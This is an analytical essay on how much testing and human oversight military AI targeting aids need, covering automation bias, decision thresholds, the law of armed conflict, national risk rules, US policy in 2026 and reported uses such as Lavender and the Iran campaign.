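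The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that the pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI during the dogfights. Defense News reports more broadly that they never had to take over. This is hard to reconcile with Josh Wallin's account that test pilots switched the AI off when it tried novel manoeuvres, unless "had to" excludes cases where pilots chose to. A pilot who stops a manoeuvre that would have been safe may be showing algorithm aversion, or may have good reasons that the developers missed. To measure whether pilots' trust matches the evidence, a programme should record every voluntary disconnection and work out afterwards what the AI would have done next.

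The flights also cannot have given pilots much direct evidence about any one AI. Even if a single unchanged system had flown all 21 flights without needing a takeover, we could conclude under the zero-failure rule only that it needed one on fewer than about 13% of flights. But FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. The pilots had better reasons to trust the process around the AI, which included a gradual build-up from defensive manoeuvres, engineers who explained each change, and a switch within reach. Their calm does not show how far they would have trusted the AI without these safeguards.

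Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A on 3 May 2024 while AI agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Like the French supervisor's parachute jump, one uneventful flight by a senior official may persuade sceptical crews, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the system fails.

The tests continued in 2024, and Breaking Defense (2024) linked them to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. A pilot directing such a drone from another aircraft cannot feel it begin an odd turn and may have no time to correct it. The trust that test pilots gained on board may not suit that role, so the Air Force would need to measure reliance again with pilots who supervise from a distance while flying their own aircraft.

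### When a better aid makes operators less careful

Making an automated aid more reliable can weaken human checks on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Konaev and colleagues describe the same tendency in skilled pilots and air traffic controllers, who were worse at noticing malfunctions when a reliable system was in control than when they worked manually. An analyst who checks a hundred of a system's marks and finds them all correct has some reason to check the next one less carefully.

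A more accurate aid is usually no more dangerous, even if operators check it less. Suppose the vehicle aid makes ten false marks per 1,000 vehicles at ally A's limit, and an operator catches half of them, so five get through. If engineers improve the aid until it makes only one false mark, at most one gets through, even if the operator stops checking altogether. The older aid would have been safer only if the operator had caught more than nine in ten of its errors.

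A small improvement in the aid's test results, however, can leave the aid and operator together performing slightly worse. If engineers reduce the false marks from ten to eight, but the operator's catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, the number of false marks that get through rises from five to between five and six.

Even a large improvement in an aid can lead the accepting authority to underestimate how many errors will get through. If the authority assumes that the operator still catches half of the errors, it will expect 0.5 false marks per 1,000 vehicles to get through from the improved aid. If the operator has stopped checking, one per 1,000 will get through, twice as many as expected. An operator who approves every mark without looking also no longer counts as an independent safeguard under MIL-STD-882E.

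Commanders may also change how they use the aid. War on the Rocks describes behavioural adaptation, people's tendency to take more risks with technology they believe is safe. After good results near a front line, a commander might send the aid over a distant city, where military vehicles are rarer, so a larger share of its marks would be wrong.

More verification of the model therefore calls for more verification of its users. One step is to give users specific test results and limits instead of a general assurance. The cadets responded to the words "extensive testing", so soldiers may well respond to a statement such as "no false marks on 299 civilian vehicles in June; not tested in snow". Neither experiment addressed whether they would then be more careful when snow fell.

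Testers can also measure how well operators check the aid by planting known false marks among the real ones, with no weapon connected, and counting how many the operators catch. By the zero-failure rule, an operator who catches all of 29 planted errors has shown, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 10%. The errors should be as rare as they will be in service, because a sudden run of them would make operators more alert than usual. At ally B's limit, where about one mark in 20 is false, testers would have to spread the 29 errors over roughly 580 marks and several ordinary shifts, without warning the operators when to expect them. They should repeat the exercise after any update that noticeably changes the aid's accuracy. If operators miss most of the planted errors, the accepting authority should judge the aid as if nobody were checking it.

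## What makes the remaining risk acceptable

An accepting authority deciding whether a unit may act on the vehicle aid's marks has to consider how bad a wrong attack is and how much a correct one is worth, even if it knows exactly how often the marks are right.

### When acting on a mark pays

Let b now stand for the benefit of acting on a correct mark, rather than for the base rate, and let h stand for the harm of acting on a false one. If a mark has probability p of being right, acting on it brings an average benefit of pb and an average harm of (1 − p)h. Acting pays when the benefit is larger:

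pb > (1 − p)h

Adding ph to both sides gives p(b + h) > h, so

p > h / (b + h)

The confidence a state needs before acting on a mark depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false mark to the benefit from a correct one. A state that weighs them equally should act on any mark that is more likely right than wrong. A state that considers the harm nine times as large as the benefit should act only if the mark is at least 90% likely to be right (9/10). At fifty to one, the threshold is about 98% (50/51).

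About 66% of the marks are correct at ally A's limit and 95% at ally B's. At those rates, if no operator checks the marks further, states with these three weightings would decide as follows.

| Harm of a false mark relative to the benefit of a correct one | Share of marks that must be right | At 66% right | At 95% right | Highest false-alarm rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Accept | Accept | 1.9% | 154 |
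| Nine to one | 90% | Refuse | Accept | 0.22% | 1,390 |
| Fifty to one | 98% | Refuse | Refuse | 0.039% | 7,725 |

The last two columns assume that 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military and that the aid finds 95% of them. The first gives the false-alarm rate at which acting on the aid's marks is no longer worthwhile. The second gives the number of tests, all without a false mark, needed to show with 95% confidence that the aid's rate is below that limit. Even if the three states agreed about every test result, the strictest would need about fifty times as many tests as the most lenient, so nobody can say when a programme has tested enough until it settles its weighting.

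Officials who are reluctant to put a number on civilian deaths can instead work out the weighting that a decision implies. An authority that lets a unit act on unchecked marks at ally A's limit is assuming that a false mark does less than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. If the unit then flies the same aid over a distant city, where only 16% of marks are right, acting on them is justified only if a false mark does less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good, a weighting few ministers would defend in public.

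Operators can usually check a mark before deciding whether to act on it. Checking has a downside, c, which may be money, an analyst's time, or the chance that a rocket launcher drives away. If the check catches every false mark, checking first is better than acting at once whenever (1 − p)h is greater than c. When p is 66%, a state that weighs harm and benefit equally should check first if c is less than about a third of the benefit of a correct mark.

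Testers also have to make a value judgment before the evidence is complete, when they choose the confidence level required to approve an aid. A higher level means rejecting more good aids, and a lower one means approving more bad ones. Testers can use statistics to describe both mistakes, but not to decide which is worse.

### What to compare the aid with

A unit that rejects the aid will still look for military vehicles in some other way that also produces errors. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted agencies to set performance standards for machines relative to humans. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay in military ethics, similarly argues that testers should compare an AI system with the available alternatives.

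Whether the aid is acceptable can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose analysts working alone find 16 of the 20 military vehicles and wrongly mark 2% of the civilian ones, or about 20. At ally A's limit, the aid finds 19 and makes about ten false marks, so it beats the analysts on both counts. But if the unit already has an older aid that finds 19 and makes five false marks, the new aid is worse than the one it would replace. The analysts and both aids would all fail a standard that allowed no errors.

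Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might do better. But an aid with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it examines more cases. Analysts who examine 1,000 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly mark 2% make 20 false marks, while an aid that examines 10,000 and wrongly marks 1% makes 100.

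Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a standard. They argue that AI fails in unpredictable ways that differ from human failures, so engineers should treat it like other safety-critical technology and set a threshold for each application. Their example of numerical thresholds is safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4 and limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. If each civilian vehicle counts as one chance for the aid to fail, ally A's limit of 1% falls on the boundary between levels 1 and 2, and ally B's 0.1% on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Someone must still decide which level a targeting aid should meet.

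Their objection is a good reason not to approve an aid just because its average error rate matches a person's. An aid doesn't tire, but it may mistake the same farm truck for a military vehicle on every drone in the fleet, which a hundred separate analysts would be unlikely to do. The objection is a weaker reason to ignore how analysts perform without the aid. If they make twenty false marks where the aid would have made ten, refusing it also endangers civilians. A fair comparison would therefore cover the error rate, the kinds of error and the number of errors per day.

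### Whose harm counts

An overall false-alarm rate is the same whether ten errors each endanger a different family or all endanger the same one. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War, distinguished two ways of adding up harm, and Khlaaf and Myers West use his distinction to criticise military AI. In an individual value system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. In modern terms, individual risk is one person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people.

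The vehicle aid could satisfy ally A's limit while putting a few people at high risk. Suppose one model of farm truck makes up 2% of civilian vehicles, and the aid wrongly marks half of those trucks and no other civilian vehicles. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1%, but a civilian who drives that truck past the drone has a one-in-two chance of being wrongly marked. A state that cares about individual risk would limit the false-alarm rate for each common type of vehicle as well as the average.

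States may also give some people's lives more weight than others'. A correct mark often saves soldiers on the operator's own side, while a false one mostly harms foreign civilians. If a state that puts the ratio of harm from a false mark to benefit from a correct one at nine to one then counts each civilian life at a third of its former weight, the ratio falls to three to one, and the required share of correct marks falls from 90% to 75%. An ally whose aircraft share airspace with an automated air defence system will want its own crews counted at full weight, especially after the Patriot shootings of 2003.

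The way a military estimates civilian harm sometimes determines which civilians it counts. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used data from phone towers to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect. According to the press report they quote, it did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. An estimate made this way can leave out those children even if nobody decides that they matter less.

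Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to set risk tolerances. They draw on Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. This would make the weights easier to challenge, but in a war abroad, many of the people at risk would still have no vote in the country that sets the tolerance.

### Harms that no benefit outweighs

The decision rule assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, which many people reject. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ban would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. One ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding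 global rules*, 2026). For people who accept this objection, further accuracy tests would not make these weapons acceptable.

A defender of trade-offs can answer that war already involves them. The law allows attacks that are expected to harm civilians, provided the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A state that refused every such trade-off could hardly defend its own civilians against an invader.

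But that permission concerns bystanders near a military target. When a unit acts on a false mark, the civilian vehicle is itself the target. Someone can therefore accept that a lawful strike may injure people nearby and still reject a policy when the authority knows in advance that a third of the vehicles attacked under it will be civilian. One way to accommodate both views is to set some limits first and weigh harms and benefits only within them, which is roughly how the law of armed conflict works.

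### The floor set by the law of armed conflict

That law covers every use of AI in war, including decision aids, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. It has three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

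These rules can forbid what the decision rule recommends. At 66%, a state that weighs harm and benefit equally would gain on average by acting on every mark. But a commander who had time for a second look and skipped it would still have neglected a feasible precaution. None of the three rules sets a minimum percentage, because what is feasible or excessive depends on the circumstances of each attack.

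The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the law also prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives. The ICRC considers this especially relevant to systems that keep learning after activation, since their users may be unable to predict what they will do. The paper defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it covers the autonomous selector but not the adviser.

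A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC concludes that the commander has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere and at any time while the weapon is active. This is manageable for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under supervision, and most present autonomous weapons attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians. It is much harder when the targets are pickup trucks. Unlike a rocket launcher, which is military by nature, a pickup becomes a military target through its use, and an aid that recognises shapes may be unable to tell who is driving.

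Not every government accepts the ICRC's conclusions, and states have not agreed on new rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a UN arms conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

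Existing law specifies when many states must examine a new weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer might therefore reject a weapon outright, or might permit the vehicle aid near a front line but forbid its use over a city. Such a restriction would give the operating envelope legal force.

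The requirement is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 article reporting that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions separately oblige every state to check a weapon before fielding it, though this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. Article 36 lets each state assign the review to a standing committee or a single official, but whoever conducts it must be able to understand the test results.

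Testing can give these reviewers evidence that legal argument cannot. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive, and proposes testing an aid on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes. For a system that recommends strikes, testers would check whether it offers less harmful options, such as a smaller bomb, and advises against an attack that would cause excessive harm.

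Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells evaluations of AI models, so the company stands to gain if armed forces take this advice. The advice is still useful for measuring how often a system goes wrong. But more pictures of trucks will not help a system distinguish between trucks that differ only in who is inside. And testers who score a recommendation as proportionate have already made the judgement about excessive harm that they want the system to reproduce.

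### The argument from urgency

States that meet the legal minimum can still disagree about how much testing to require. The main argument for requiring less is urgency. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made this argument in a January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the US government's current name for the Department of Defense. He told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which could mean a model's fit with its users' aims or agreement among offices. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

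The argument is that armed forces are justified in testing less because testing takes time, early fielding gives an advantage, and rivals will not wait.

Testing takes time, and faster model releases make the delay matter more. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, so a three-month test campaign might finish after the unit had switched to a newer model. However, his strategy gives no figures for how long testing takes or how much of the total delay it causes. He also lists data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring among the blockers. His later guidance on counter-drone weapons targets lengthy approval processes, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Shortening the wait for approvals would speed up fielding without removing any tests. So would hiring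 more testers, or running the aid alongside analysts, with its output hidden from them, while lawyers negotiate the contract.

Some historical evidence supports early fielding. Horowitz cites breech-loading and repeating rifles, which were mature by the start of the American Civil War. Leading Union generals distrusted them and preferred familiar muzzle-loaders, and the delay probably harmed the army's performance. The case for speed is also strong when an enemy is already using a new weapon. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

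The rifles worked, though, so the example shows the harm of distrusting a proven technology and doesn't support adopting an unproven one. Horowitz also warns that users tend to be overconfident early in a technology's life, and that early accidents can turn an organisation against the whole technology. A force that fields a faulty aid this year may therefore get a good one later than a force that waited. Khlaaf and Myers West add that commercial models can bring security weaknesses, because an enemy may tamper with the data or software they depend on. The advantage of early fielding thus depends on how well the system works, which the omitted tests would have measured.

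The premise that rivals will not wait is hard to verify. *Just preparation for war* points out that AI capability lies in software, which outsiders cannot see, and that any estimate of it soon goes out of date. A cautious government may therefore assume the worst and hurry, and its rival, seeing this, may do the same. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. A state that cuts its testing because it expects its rivals to cut theirs can help make that happen. The essay advises governments to avoid speaking of an "AI arms race" and to publish how they test, without revealing technical details.

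Rivals also have reasons to test. Horowitz observes that "militaries want their systems to work", and a rival that fields an unreliable weapon first may gain little from it. This is some reassurance, but a government cannot rely on it completely, because a rival may accept more accidents than its opponent would or may succeed with less testing.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only for tests that cost more than they save. Suppose a test takes m months, and having the system in service would save B lives a month. Suppose also that the test has a probability q of revealing a flaw that engineers can fix and that would otherwise cost L lives. Testing first is better when

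qL > mB

If a test takes two months and the system would save five lives a month, ten people die who would have lived had the force not waited. If the test has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that would kill 200 people, it saves 20 lives on average, so the force should test first. If the chance is only one in fifty, the test saves four lives on average, and the force should field the system. The answer can differ for each test, so a general instruction to do less testing is hard to justify. A week spent planting false marks among real ones may be worthwhile even when a six-month trial is not.

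Hegseth has called barriers in test and evaluation "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Delay is a risk, and it appears on the right-hand side of the inequality, but the strategy estimates neither side. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But none of the measures named in the strategy is an error rate, so the department could meet all its targets without learning how often its systems fail.

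Khlaaf and Myers West object more broadly that talk of an arms race lowers the thresholds themselves. They contrast this with the Cold War, when American engineers developed strict risk thresholds for nuclear technology despite a real arms race. Starr, for example, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The precedent shows that a state can keep strict thresholds while competing with a dangerous rival. It is weaker evidence for weapons, because delaying a power station does not leave soldiers exposed to an enemy.

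They mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for taking over a decision that belongs to the public. The 2026 strategy does not fit that account well, because Hegseth, a cabinet member, chose to put speed first and told the department to use models free of company policies that restrict lawful military uses. Their complaint about missing public deliberation still applies, since he made the choice in a memorandum to Pentagon leaders and commanders.

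*Just preparation for war* argues that rigorous testing is a moral duty that begins before any war. The essay extends the just war tradition, which covers when and how a state may fight, to how a state may prepare. Untested weapons make unlawful killing more likely once fighting starts, and they can also make war itself more likely. During a crisis, the other side might mistake an autonomous system's unintended behavior for a deliberate attack. The possible loss L therefore includes a war that neither government wanted.

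The essay accepts some risk of failure, provided the system fails without causing wider harm, and it recommends releasing functions gradually. It quotes a comparison with medical residents, who take on riskier unsupervised tasks step by step. Fielding a system in stages gives a force some of the benefit of early use without exposing civilians to the worst errors.

A duty to test before war is hardest to apply to a country already under attack, where each month of delay may lead to deaths that the system could have prevented. In a country at peace, B is usually much smaller and consists mainly of deterrence and practice. In his strategy, Hegseth tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which means counting a wartime benefit even in peacetime. A defender of the strategy could reply that if a force waits for war before fielding AI, its soldiers will be harmed while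 it learns to use it. That is a good reason to begin trials and training early, when a month of testing would still lead to few deaths.

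## How national risk tolerances differ

Governments rarely state how many mistaken deaths they would accept from a weapon, but several have done so for trains, factories and chemical plants. Their civil rules show how states can agree on the size of a risk and still set different limits on it.

### Four civil rules and one risk

British law requires employers to make the risks they create for workers and the public "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the key case, from 1949, a mine owner had not secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court ruled that owners must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and are excused only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A firm would therefore probably have to pay £1.5 million for a safety measure that would prevent harm valued at £1 million. The regulator, the Health and Safety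 Executive (HSE), has no formula for how large the disproportion must be, and it does not consider whether a particular firm can afford the measure. Under its 2001 guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE also normally considers a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for a member of the public.

French rules for railways, metros and trams require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the equivalent one already running. This principle is called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new metro may therefore have riskier doors if better brakes make up for them.

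German railway engineers use natural death rates to set risk limits for new technical systems. Children between 5 and 15 have the lowest death rate of any age group, which the engineers put at 2 in 10,000 a year. Under their minimum-mortality test, a new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death. The fraction is small because people are exposed to many technical systems at once.

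The Netherlands sets numerical limits for sites that handle dangerous substances. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes the Dutch limits as they stood in the late 2000s. The yearly chance of an accident killing someone at a given spot in a residential area could be at most 1 in a million. Accidents that killed ten or more people had to be rarer than once in 100,000 years, and those that killed a hundred or more had to be a hundred times rarer than that.

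No state applies these rules to foreign civilians in a war, but the vehicle aid can show how much a rule's form matters. Suppose a civilian drives past the drone 100 times a year. At ally B's limit, the aid wrongly marks the vehicle 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 false marks gets past later checks and ends in a fatal attack. The driver's yearly risk of death is 100 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The analysts the aid would replace wrongly mark 2% of civilian vehicles, and their marks go through the same checks.

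| Rule | What it governs | Verdict on the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: as low as reasonably practicable | Risks from work, to workers and the public | At the upper limit for the public, so acceptable only if any further reduction would cost grossly too much |
| France: at least as good as existing systems | Railways, metros and trams | Pass, because the analysts create twenty times the risk |
| Germany: minimum mortality | Railways | Fail, at ten times the limit |
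| Netherlands: numerical limits | Homes near hazardous sites | Fail, at a hundred times the limit |

The same state often uses different rules in different sectors, so a single row does not show a country's general attitude to risk. The Danish review found that German regulators relied on fixed safety distances for chemical plants and did not estimate the frequency of accidents. Neighbouring regions with a common language can differ too. The Netherlands and Flanders had the same limit on risk to an individual, but Flanders tolerated ten times the frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths.

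Like the German railway engineers, the Danish agency defended its limit by comparing it with the lowest death rate in the population. The Danish limit of 1 in a million was about 1% of that rate, whereas the German test allows 5%. Mortality statistics don't show which percentage is right.

### American rules on paper

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that programmes test weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would select and attack people or vehicles on their own, both before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old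 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an American colonel who thought in 2021 that it did.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that it still excluded cyber systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines whether the vehicle aid needs senior review. The autonomous selector would need it, but the adviser would not, even if operators approved nearly every mark the adviser made.

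Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy makes these tests easier to skip. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so the monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements appears able to waive the directive's tests too. The Department of War's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models also leaves little time for testing. Ally A needs 2,990 tests to cover ten separate conditions, which is about 100 a day for 30 days. Testers could run that many with stored video but hardly with flights.

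Orders to move quickly have not always sped up the work. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security with a new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) fairly describes the change in emphasis as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, but Trump also made assurance one of the policy's four pillars. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than an approved operating envelope normally covers.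 The memorandum gives no error rates for these requirements.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and doesn't fund it. They are largely right about the funding, since Trump made a planned AI test range depend on future appropriations. But he did assign some of the work, giving the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. The Pentagon also had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument in Washington over that update, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update might radically change the American approach. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

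Congress may prevent the board from changing some of these rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write human judgment and responsibility into law. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

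A written rule also needs people to apply it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

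By the same month, the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The department agreed to address its staffing and to write a charter for the council that coordinates this work. Hegseth's push for speed probably does not explain these gaps, because GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before he issued the strategy. The department had not fully carried out even its more cautious 2022 policy.

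### Britain, Japan and China on paper

Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, lets officials judge how much evidence is enough but is more specific about who answers for the decision. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the projects with the gravest ethical risks go to senior officials or ministers. The Ministry of Defence's general safety rules also require risks to life to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. An official who skips an affordable safety test should therefore be able to explain why its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Those rules mainly concern accidents, while the law of armed conflict governs harm to foreign civilians from attacks. Although the directive is cautious, Britain also wants to move quickly, and its 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" linking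 sensors and weapons by 2027.

Japan's Ministry of Defense published its guideline on responsible AI in defence equipment in June 2025. Officials classify a project as high or low risk by how much the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive power. A high-risk project then goes through a legal and policy review, which would reject a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and a technical review of areas including reliability, safety and the operator's ability to intervene. A missile that picks its own target would face much closer scrutiny than software that schedules repairs. The guideline covers research and development and contains no numerical limit, so a reviewer could not use it to judge whether ally A or ally B had chosen the right false-alarm rate.

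China has published more about its diplomatic position on autonomous weapons than about how it tests them. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. It has since proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons while allowing others. A weapon with an off switch could fall outside such a ban even if it often hit civilians. China introduced new regulations for testing military equipment in 2022, but it has not published error limits for AI, or any test results or accident reports from which outsiders could infer those limits.

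Chinese military experts worry about reliability. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. This is evidence against the assumption that China's armed forces will field any system that works once. But the experts writing in these journals do not decide whether to accept the risk that remains after testing, and their concerns may not reach the officials who do.

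### Ukraine's comparison with the drone it already has

Ukraine has fielded AI faster than any of these governments, mostly for a narrow task. An operator flies a small attack drone by video and chooses a target. Russian jamming often cuts the link during the final approach, and software then keeps the drone on target. In a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

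These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but an improvement that large would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. Ukraine's reasoning resembles the French railway rule. A guidance program that misses a quarter of the time looks acceptable when compared with a human pilot who misses at least four times out of five. The comparison covers only hits on targets that a person has already chosen, and a program that chose the targets itself would need different evidence.

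The Ukrainian government also runs Test in Ukraine, a programme begun in 2025 that lets foreign companies send their weapons to Ukrainian units at the front and receive reports on how they performed. Moving quickly has not removed all doubts about automation in Ukraine. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in an American strike on an Iranian school.

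### Lavender and the 90% figure

The most specific public figure for the accuracy an armed force has accepted from military AI comes from anonymous Israeli officers. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that about two weeks into the war in Gaza, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marks by hand and found about 90% of them correct, the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender's lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

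If the report is accurate, officials knew that about one mark in ten was wrong. By the rule in the previous section, acting on such marks without a further check makes sense only if a wrong mark does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. A sample of 300 with 30 errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people wrongly marked out of 37,000.

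The check could also have missed errors in the labels. One source told Abraham that the system's trainers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Anyone who checked the sample using the same definition would have counted a wrongly marked civil defence worker as a correct identification.

Targeting errors may not have been the main danger to civilians. The officers said that the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. In 100 such attacks, a 10% error rate would mean ten wrongly chosen targets, while the rule would have allowed 1,500 to 2,000 bystander deaths. The bystander figures are upper limits and do not show how many people died. Still, a perfect model would have removed only a small part of the risk that the reported rules allowed.

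The army denied the central claim in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently.

Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new members of armed groups, though he said people make the decisions. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Lavender gave Gaza's residents scores for suspected membership, and criticised the data behind it. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that, according to former military leaders, Arabic-language tools missed important slang. But nobody has published the sample check, so outsiders cannot confirm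 the 90% figure or learn exactly what the checkers counted as correct.

### The campaign against Iran and the school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used AI on a larger scale. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data. The first day's rate of about one target every 86 seconds does not prove that the review was careless, because fifty analysts on duty around the clock could have spent more than an hour on each target. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked the targets or how long they took.

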